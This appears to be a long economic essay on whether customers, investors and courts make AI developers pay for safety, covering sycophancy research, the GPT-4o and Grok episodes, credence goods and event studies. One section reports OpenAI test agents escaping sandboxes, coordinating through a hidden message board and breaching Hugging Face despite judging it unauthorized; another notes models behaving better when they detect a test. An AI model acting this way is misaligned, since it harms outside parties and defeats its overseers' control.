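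Amodei's statements suggest that customers don't pay for all of Anthropic's safety work. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was, and that the delay "had real commercial consequences". *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. An updated article by Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "all this safety stuff" makes the commercial pressure even harder to bear. As a chief executive preparing to sell shares, Amodei has little reason to invent such costs, though he may have some reason to publicize what Anthropic gives up for safety.

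Customers can still fund safeguards they didn't ask for. According to Kahn, Anthropic removes some research on dangerous viruses from Claude's training data and uses other AI models to screen users' requests and Claude's answers. A bank that buys Claude to modernize old software also gets these protections, and its fees help pay for them. This works as long as Claude's coding is good enough that customers will pay the extra cost. If a rival matched Claude's coding and reliability but left out the virus safeguards, the bank would have no commercial reason to object.

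## When do users prefer a less safe system, or fail to notice it?

Some customers would rather not have a safeguard because it gets in the way of something they enjoy or want to do, whereas the bank is only indifferent to the virus safeguards. A developer that drops such a safeguard gains users and saves money. Other customers would gladly pay for a safer model but can't tell which model is safer, so the developer doesn't gain sales by taking extra care.

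### Advice that flatters

AI chatbots tend to agree with their users too readily and praise them too much, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Agreement is pleasant, even for someone who needed to hear that they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the effects of sycophancy, with 1,604 people. The version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, for 2,405 people in all.

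The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what a user has done. The models approved 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the person asking, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot, which was about as flattering as commercial models for half of them and critical for the rest. All participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

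| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare average ratings after flattery with those after criticism. Flattery had its smallest effect in the most realistic experiment, but the effect was still clear after a single conversation.

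Participants also preferred the chatbot that had this effect on them. In the live chat, they rated the quality of the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. A developer that trained a franker chatbot could expect worse ratings from the users who benefited.

These are stated intentions, though, and because the alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of the user, people may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6%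 chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### The GPT-4o episode

In spring 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the feedback it used to train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The ratings, together with other changes, probably weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

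OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off, but OpenAI followed the users' preference and released the update on 25 April.

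Complaints began immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days after the release. Users seemed to have rejected an unsafe product faster than any court or regulator could have.

But the version OpenAI restored, from late March, also flattered people. Altman said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and it remained the default for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't prove that flattery was the cause, though some of the families have sued.

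Users may have objected to the April version but tolerated the March one because they notice some kinds of sycophancy more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into fawning, excitement and uncritical agreement. People trusted a chatbot less if they found it fawning and more if they found it excited. Uncritical agreement, arguably the most dangerous of the three, had almost no relation to trust. If this holds outside the laboratory, complaints will reduce fawning but not the bad advice that comes from uncritical agreement.

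In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users were furious and organized under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought the old model back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work.

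Some of these people had built a business around GPT-4o, some thought GPT-5 was less creative, and many resented having no choice, so it would be too simple to say that they were demanding flattery. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified nearly 10% of a larger collection of about 57,000 posts as being about user rights and the governance of AI. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, a tiny and unusually vocal part of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

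OpenAI seems to have worried more about its internal figures than about the protest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. This is the clearest evidence in the episode that OpenAI believed a safer model was driving customers away.

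OpenAI changed how it approves updates. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if users rate the model well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But it also moved towards what the protesters wanted. OpenAI (2026) says that their feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth.

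OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most people evidently either didn't care enough to pick the old model from a menu or found the new ones warm enough. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on the few who cared enough to try to recreate it.

### Uses that harm someone else

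A person who asks an AI system to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph gets what they want, and the harm to the classmate is an externality. A safeguard against this use can only reduce the developer's sales, unless allowing the use would drive away other customers.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how large this demand can be. Users of Musk's social network X could publicly ask Grok's account there to alter a photograph. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the account over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, using a broader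 definition, estimated three million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children.

Some of the people in the pictures had agreed to them. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that adult performers asked Grok to undress photographs of themselves to attract attention. But the number of requests to undress other people was clearly very large.

The backlash over sexualized images didn't visibly reduce Grok's use. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites estimates that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. In January, Grok was also among the ten most downloaded apps in Apple's App Store for the first time, with about 7 million downloads, Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* estimates. X's head of product boasted of record engagement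 early that month, without mentioning the images.

It is unclear how much of this growth came from the images. Grok's share had already risen from 1.9% to 14% during 2025, before the surge in requests. An analyst told Reuters that the growth was probably due mainly to promotion on X, which puts Grok in its navigation bar and includes it in some subscriptions. Still, the figures suggest that too few customers left in disgust to outweigh the growth from other causes.

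X first limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, which sharply reduced the number of images. About a week later, it stopped Grok's X account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. By then, victims were protesting publicly and several governments, including those of Britain and India, had opened investigations. The restrictions applied to the account, where everyone could see the images, but not to Grok's own app and website, where people could make them privately. Reuters found in February that the chatbot still made such images on request.

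Grok was also meeting a demand that already existed. Indicator reports that specialized "nudifier" apps "make millions and reach millions". If a large developer refuses these requests, some of the people making them will go to a smaller developer with less of a reputation to lose.

### Safety that buyers can't see

Many people want a safe chatbot for themselves or their children but can't buy one with confidence. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains the problem, mainly using the example of used cars, whose owners know much more about the faults than buyers do. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only for an average one, so owners of good cars don't want to sell.

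Suppose a careful developer spends $24 a month per user on a chatbot and a careless one spends $8. Parents would pay $30 a month for a safe chatbot and $10 for an unsafe one. If half the chatbots on offer are safe and parents can't tell which, they will pay up to $20 for any chatbot. The careful developer can't cover its costs at that price, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. Parents then expect only unsafe chatbots, and the price falls to $10. They can no longer buy a safe chatbot, even though they would pay $30 for one and it costs only $24 to provide.

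Careful developers can survive if at least 70% of the chatbots are safe, because the average chatbot is then worth $24 or more, enough to cover their costs. They would still be under pressure, because they could earn more by dropping their safety work and charging the same price. If 80% are safe, every developer can charge $26, so a careful developer earns $2 per user and a careless one earns $18. Used cars are different, because an owner can't make money by adding faults to a car.

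In Akerlof's argument, the seller knows the quality of its product, but an AI developer may not. OpenAI knew sycophancy was a risk, but in April 2025 its launch process had no test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A developer that hasn't measured a fault can't warn buyers about it and may sincerely believe its product is safe.

Economists call something a *credence good* if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. A used car is different, because its faults usually show after a few months of driving. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who introduced the term in 1973, were thinking of repairs. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether the repair was necessary.

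Personal advice is also hard for users to judge, because someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologize never finds out how an apology would have gone. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Schneier (2026), describing research of this kind in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, reports that people found flattering and balanced answers equally neutral. People do notice flattery when it is strong enough. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants easily told very sycophantic chatbots from mild ones. They have more trouble noticing flattery when a chatbot agrees with them in measured, reasonable-sounding language.

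Safeguards against rare disasters are credence goods in a stronger sense. If nobody has used a model to make a virus, customers can't tell whether its safeguards worked or nobody skilled enough tried.

### Certificates, tests and safety reports

An independent certificate could solve the parents' problem. In the example, a certified chatbot would sell for $30, so a careful developer could pay up to $6 per user for the certificate and still cover its costs. But a careless developer would gain from faking the certificate at any cost below $20 per user. The certificate is therefore useful only if careful developers can earn it for $6 or less per user and careless ones can't fake it for less than $20. Careless developers can easily train a chatbot to pass a published list of test questions, and some models behave better when they appear to recognize a test.

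Published safety reports can also miss later updates and harms to ordinary users, as the GPT-4o episode showed. OpenAI describes its safety testing publicly when it launches a major new model, but it also made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. It regarded the April update as fairly subtle, didn't announce it in advance and gave few details in the release notes. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A parent who read every document would have learned little about whether the chatbot would flatter their child into a bad decision, and any certificate from the previous year would have described a different version.

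In October 2025, independent tests by Common Sense Media, which advises parents on technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o but failed to notice harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Akerlof's buyers lack this kind of information, yet OpenAI declared its Code Orange that same month. Most users had probably never heard of the comparison. Others may have understood that GPT-5 was safer and missed the old model anyway, in which case better information wouldn't have helped.

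Businesses can make better use of test results because they can employ people to read them and run their own trials, but it is less clear how often they do. The companies that told Menlo Ventures they had switched models for security and safety may never have looked at a safety report, and businesses moved to Claude 4 so quickly that outside testers had little time to examine it first.

### Do users learn?

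Markets often rely on brands when buyers can't judge quality for themselves. People buy medicine and baby food that they can't test because a well-known company has a lot to lose if it poisons them. OpenAI and Google likewise have far more to lose than the maker of an obscure nudifier app. OpenAI looked beyond short-term ratings when it withdrew its April update within days, and again when it later released a less flattering model even though it seems to have thought this would drive users away.

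Users learn best from harms that they can see and blame on the product. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Those who got the flattering one showed no sign of turning against it, though they were paid to continue, and they felt more understood as the weeks went by. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they had little reason to connect this with the chatbot.

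Severe harm is too rare for most users to learn about it from their own experience. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT caused them. That would be about 560,000 people, but the other 99.93% could use ChatGPT for years and see nothing wrong. Public discussion can make up for this only if people agree there is a problem. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy raised serious concerns, while about 10% were positive, with some users comparing the sycophancy to therapy.

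Letting users choose a chatbot's personality doesn't solve the problem, because most participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the flattering one after trying the others. A developer might do better to keep the warmth and remove the uncritical agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no significant difference to how much flattery distorted people's judgment, so the tone may be fairly harmless. But warmth and uncritical agreement are hard to separate in training. Ibrahim and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which training a model to be warm could make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

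## What do visible failures cost a developer?

A developer whose AI system fails in public can lose customers, investors and staff before any court hears a case. But this happens only if people learn about the failure, blame the right company and care enough to act. The developer may be the only one that knows what happened, or the public may see the harm without learning which model caused it. Even people who know which company is to blame may keep buying from it because they weren't the ones harmed.

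Suppose a failure would cost a developer $100 million in lost business if everyone knew the facts. If it has a 50% chance of becoming public, and people then have a 60% chance of tracing it to the developer, the combined chance is 30% and the expected loss is only $30 million.

Public records of AI failures depend heavily on journalists. The AI Incident Database collects its cases from the news, so it misses failures that no reporter hears about. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analyses 962 of its cases, with typical ones ranging from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. It acknowledges that relying on news reports limits what engineers can learn about why systems fail.

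Listed companies also disclose their risks to investors in securities filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered half of the incidents, and system failures far more often than harms to society. Disclosure seemed to follow an incident only where someone could hold the company to account. It is unclear whether the missing incidents cost the companies nothing or created financial risks that the companies failed to disclose.

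### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach to ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' full abilities, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It kept them in sandboxes, isolated computers without open access to the internet. Most of the agents behind the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

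The trouble had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in Artifactory, the system that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. Two weeks later, an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed this kind of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to an Artifactory outage in early July didn't know about the agents' message board or grasp its importance. They closed one security hole, rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

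ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Agents that were stuck began to look for answers on other companies' systems. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and they went on to take passwords and some private data. Some of them reasoned that this was probably unauthorized and continued anyway.

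They gained nothing by it. Most already had the right code but believed the test also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version didn't.

Hugging Face detected the attack and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but the public did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until OpenAI disclosed it five days later, on 21 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, by which time the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

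So the public learned of this failure and blamed the right company, but both depended partly on luck and on OpenAI's willingness to come forward. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, argues that developers largely decide how to disclose an incident and what outsiders learn. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own technical account, reports that OpenAI had missed warning signs going back weeks before that period.

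### Delays and inquiries

The first consequence for OpenAI was slower research. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". Two of its researchers told a security conference in August that the company had temporarily scaled back research, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). OpenAI also restricted access to the research model and used more computing power to monitor its agents.

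The delays soon reached models that OpenAI did plan to sell. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. After another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped most training and testing of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that the model had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

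Nobody outside OpenAI knows what these delays cost. For a company with annualized revenue of $50 billion, delaying a model that would raise sales by 10% costs about $400 million in sales each month. The loss could be larger if a rival uses the time to win customers who don't come back.

Not all of this was the market's penalty for an unsafe system, because no customer, court or regulator is known to have forced OpenAI to stop. A more reckless developer could have patched the hole, kept training and released GPT-6.1 Astra on time. In the test for safeguards, much of the cost of the delays therefore belongs to G, the amount a developer gains by skipping safety work. Part of the cost was unavoidable, because any company has to repair its systems after intruders take them over, even if the intruders are its own agents.

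The official inquiries have hurt OpenAI less so far. A senator's letter takes up executives' time and creates bad publicity, but it doesn't impose a fine. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 detailed questions and called OpenAI's decision to keep testing after it had detected rogue behaviour "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley also complained that the company had redacted many important details. A Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate the industry and that even narrow attempts have failed.

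### Did customers or investors punish OpenAI?

OpenAI's reported revenue kept growing after the breach. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* cites people who told Bloomberg that the company's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by mid-August, more than three weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Annualized revenue projects a year's sales from a shorter period, often a single month.

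OpenAI's annualised revenue in September was just under $50 billion on its usual measure. News reports late that month, based on unnamed sources, gave a misleading figure of nearly $70 billion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes most of the difference to an attempt to make OpenAI's revenue comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon. OpenAI normally leaves such sales out. Business Today gives another explanation, that investors started from $40 billion and added 70% growth.

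| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reported annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January | Start of the year | $20 billion |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility for the breach | |
| Mid-August | | Over $40 billion |
| September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 | Almost $50 billion |
| End of November | GPT-6.2 is on sale | $50 billion |

These figures rule out a mass departure of customers, but they can't show that customers were indifferent to the breach. OpenAI launched GPT-6, a flagship model that users liked, between the August and September figures. If the breach had cut revenue by 5% and the new model had then raised it by 30%, revenue would still have grown from $40 billion to more than $49 billion. OpenAI had also cut some prices, and demand for its coding agents was growing quickly. A business that wanted to leave might have had to wait for its contract to expire.

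Growth then stopped. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that November's figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, largely because GPT-6.2 had a disappointing debut. The breach is an unlikely cause, since sales had surged in the weeks when it was freshest in people's minds. City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO* reports that OpenAI had also missed revenue targets before the breach. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have contributed to the shortfall if that model would have sold better than GPT-6.2, but outsiders can't check this.

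Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and $1.25 trillion in November. The company had hoped for about $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) links the smaller fundraising target to doubts about the industry's heavy spending on data centres and does not mention the breach. A penalty of several billion dollars could be too small to detect among valuations that differ by more than $100 billion. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. Altman said in September that it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns, so the breach may have contributed to the delay.

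A customer who left OpenAI because of the breach couldn't be sure that Anthropic, the obvious alternative, was safer. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies during tests in which engineers had mistakenly given them internet access. ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* reports Anthropic's defence that the agents had used an open connection instead of breaking out of a sandbox, and that its most recent model stopped when it detected that it was in a real system.

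Anthropic's growth slowed afterwards. Its revenue rose about 45%, from $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, which was modest by its recent standards. The AI newsletter thezvi attributes the slowdown to a run of unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and strong competition from OpenAI. Others attribute it to seasonal effects. None of these explanations involves the breaches, though business buyers use "safety" in a broad sense that overlaps with concerns about data. Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81 billion, the most of any listing ever. The shares fell below their listing price at one point but were 45% above it by early December.

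A developer can also lose staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that each cared more about beating its rivals than about safety. One resignation does little damage, but a developer that lost many of its best researchers would struggle to replace them.

### Customers who kept their agents on a shorter lead

Customers who stay with a developer after a failure can respond by limiting what AI agents may do. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed businesses in July and again in August about letting agents change live software based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026) reports in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* that, among businesses using autonomous agents, the share that allowed such changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% to 56%. The share that expected to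 keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The timing fits the breach, but the survey didn't establish a cause. Many respondents had other reasons for caution. Of those that tested their AI before using it, 61% had seen a feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. The two surveys also reached different groups of volunteers, and the August group had only 140 people. The share of respondents using OpenAI's own testing tools supposedly rose from 31% to 59% in a single month, which makes me suspect that the groups differed in ways that could also explain some of the fall in trust. However, Plumb notes that trust fell even more steeply among people with the final say over purchases, from 88% to 61%.

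Even if the breach caused the change, it did little harm to OpenAI in particular. These customers became warier of agents in general and apparently used more of OpenAI's tools to check them.

Many organizations had already pulled back from AI projects before July. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* reports that 76% of organizations in a survey for the security company Aikido had stopped, restricted or reversed an AI project within a year. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that in a survey for the communications company Sinch, 74% had shut down or rolled back a customer service agent, yet 98% were increasing their investment in AI. Both sponsors sell products meant to help with such problems. The figures still suggest that businesses try to fix failed agents and seldom give up on AI because of them.

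Security professionals told ITWeb of much the same reaction to the breach. Anna Collard of KnowBe4, a security training company, knew of nobody who was cancelling agent programmes, but said that boards now asked whether suppliers could prove their agents were contained. Richard Ford of Integrity360 said that customers who had seen the headlines were asking to have AI agents attack the customers' own systems to find weaknesses. For these customers, the breach advertised what agents can do. OpenAI now plans to launch models customized for cybersecurity, and the breach may have helped the company sell those capabilities even though it exposed poor control of its agents.

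### Why Cruise lost its business

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, paid far more for a single accident. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. According to the department, Cruise hadn't initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business,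 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Cruise needed a permit to operate, so one agency could shut down its main product within a day. OpenAI needs no such permit to sell ChatGPT, and it says the breach didn't affect its customers' data or how its products work. Cruise's case also involved one badly injured victim and a car with the company's name on the side, so it was obvious whom to blame. In OpenAI's case, the victim was another technology company, whose chief executive thanked OpenAI in the July announcement for its collaboration. Two months after the breach, Nvidia agreed to buy that company for almost $13 billion.

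Money also mattered. Cruise earned very little and depended on an owner that was losing patience, whereas investors were competing to fund OpenAI. When General Motors withdrew, it cited the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The accident may only have hastened a decision the company would have made anyway. But Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and continued to grow, so the penalty fell only on the company that had failed.

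Cruise's lack of candour probably made its punishment much worse. A developer could conclude that it is better off being honest about its failures, and OpenAI's prompt disclosure is consistent with that. A developer could also conclude that failures carry the least risk for it when no regulator has the power to examine them.

### What share prices can measure

Economists estimate what a failure costs a listed company with an *event study*, which compares the movement of its share price after some news with the movement they would otherwise have expected. The usual method first estimates how the shares normally follow the market:

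expected return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The numbers a and b come from the share's past behaviour. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5, so the shares usually fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. If the market falls 1% and the shares fall 5% on the day after an accident, the abnormal return is −3.5%. If the company was worth $200 billion, investors have cut its value by $7 billion. If they expect repairs and lawsuits to cost $2 billion, the other $5 billion is roughly what they expect it to lose in other ways, such as sales to customers who no longer trust it.

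Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, because news can leak early and investors can take time to react. *Stock price reaction to power outages following extreme weather events* (2022), for example, adds them up from two trading days before a power cut in Texas to two days after it. A longer period captures more of the reaction but also more unrelated news.

Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman applied the method to recalls of drugs and cars in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). Drug companies lost about 6% of their market value around a recall, far more than it cost them to withdraw and destroy the product. Car makers lost less, but still more than the repairs cost. These results suggest that investors can severely penalize a company for a dangerous product. But George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the evidence on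 cars in 1988 and found little sign that recalls hurt shareholders.

In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's shares fell by about 2.2% after a crash for which it was to blame, and didn't fall significantly after other crashes. They attributed about 42% of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. Investors could tell the two kinds of crash apart because early evidence often points to the cause and official investigators examine every crash, but AI has few investigators of this kind.

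Drugs and flights mostly endanger the people who buy them. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly studied harm to outsiders in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). Companies that broke environmental laws also lost market value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. Their customers and suppliers, who hadn't been harmed, seem to have gone on dealing with them as before. This suggests that polluters lose only what the law makes them pay, which is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes that reputation will make developers protect outsiders. Like the polluters' customers, OpenAI's customers weren't harmed by the breach of Hugging Face.

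Event studies of AI failures are scarce and weak. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21.04%, about ten times what airlines lost after crashes that were their fault. But it covers only five American companies, so one collapse could account for much of the average. Companies with AI incidents had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, and some may have been in trouble before the incidents.

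One well-known case had little to do with safety. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard, Google's chatbot, showed it making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake harmed nobody. Investors probably feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI, and that fear could push a company to release its next model sooner.

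Nobody can run an ordinary event study of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. Its backers' shares are a poor substitute, though they react to news about OpenAI. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 10% the day after reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. A study of SoftBank's shares around 21 July might detect a very large penalty, but SoftBank owns much other than its OpenAI stake.

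### When one developer's accident hurts them all

A failure can also damage companies that had no part in it. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, even if its own models did no harm (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The risk is plausible, though companies must disclose such risks to investors and have a legal motive to leave nothing out. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the growing concern about AI by proposing a ban on superintelligent AI, which would apply to careful and careless developers alike.

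Suppose that customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, $30 billion of it with a developer that then causes an accident, and they respond by cutting their spending by $6 billion. If they cut only what they spend with that developer, it loses the full $6 billion. If they become wary of AI in general and cut spending with every supplier by the same proportion, the developer loses $1.8 billion and its rivals lose $4.2 billion, however careful they have been. Shared reputation therefore weakens the incentive to be careful, because it shrinks the penalty for carelessness and takes away part of the reward for care. If customers switch to rivals instead of cutting their spending, the rivals gain what the careless developer loses. Waymo may have gained in this way from Cruise's fall.

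Jarrell and Peltzman found that recalls also hurt competitors, so the problem isn't unique to AI. These spillovers also make the penalty harder to measure, because, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns, news about one company can move the shares of others. If an accident lowers share prices across the AI industry, a study that compares the developer with an index of AI companies will understate its loss. The study will overstate the loss if rivals' shares rise because investors expect them to win the developer's customers.

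Companies that share a reputation have a reason to police each other. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect their plants, since another accident anywhere could have closed them all. The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. But its programme at first had no real way to punish members that ignored the rules, and Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme's members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that hadn't joined.

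## Which harms does liability law make developers pay for?

If AI developers are like the polluters, who seem to lose only what the law makes them pay, outsiders depend mostly on the courts. But a court won't make a company pay for every harm it helped cause. The victim has to fit the harm into a recognized legal claim, prove every part of that claim, and overcome the company's contracts and defences. A victim who fails at any of these steps bears the loss, which lowers s, the share of the harm that the developer bears.

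### What a claimant has to prove

Most accident claims allege *negligence*. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule in full to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. So far, they have not treated releasing an AI model as one of them.

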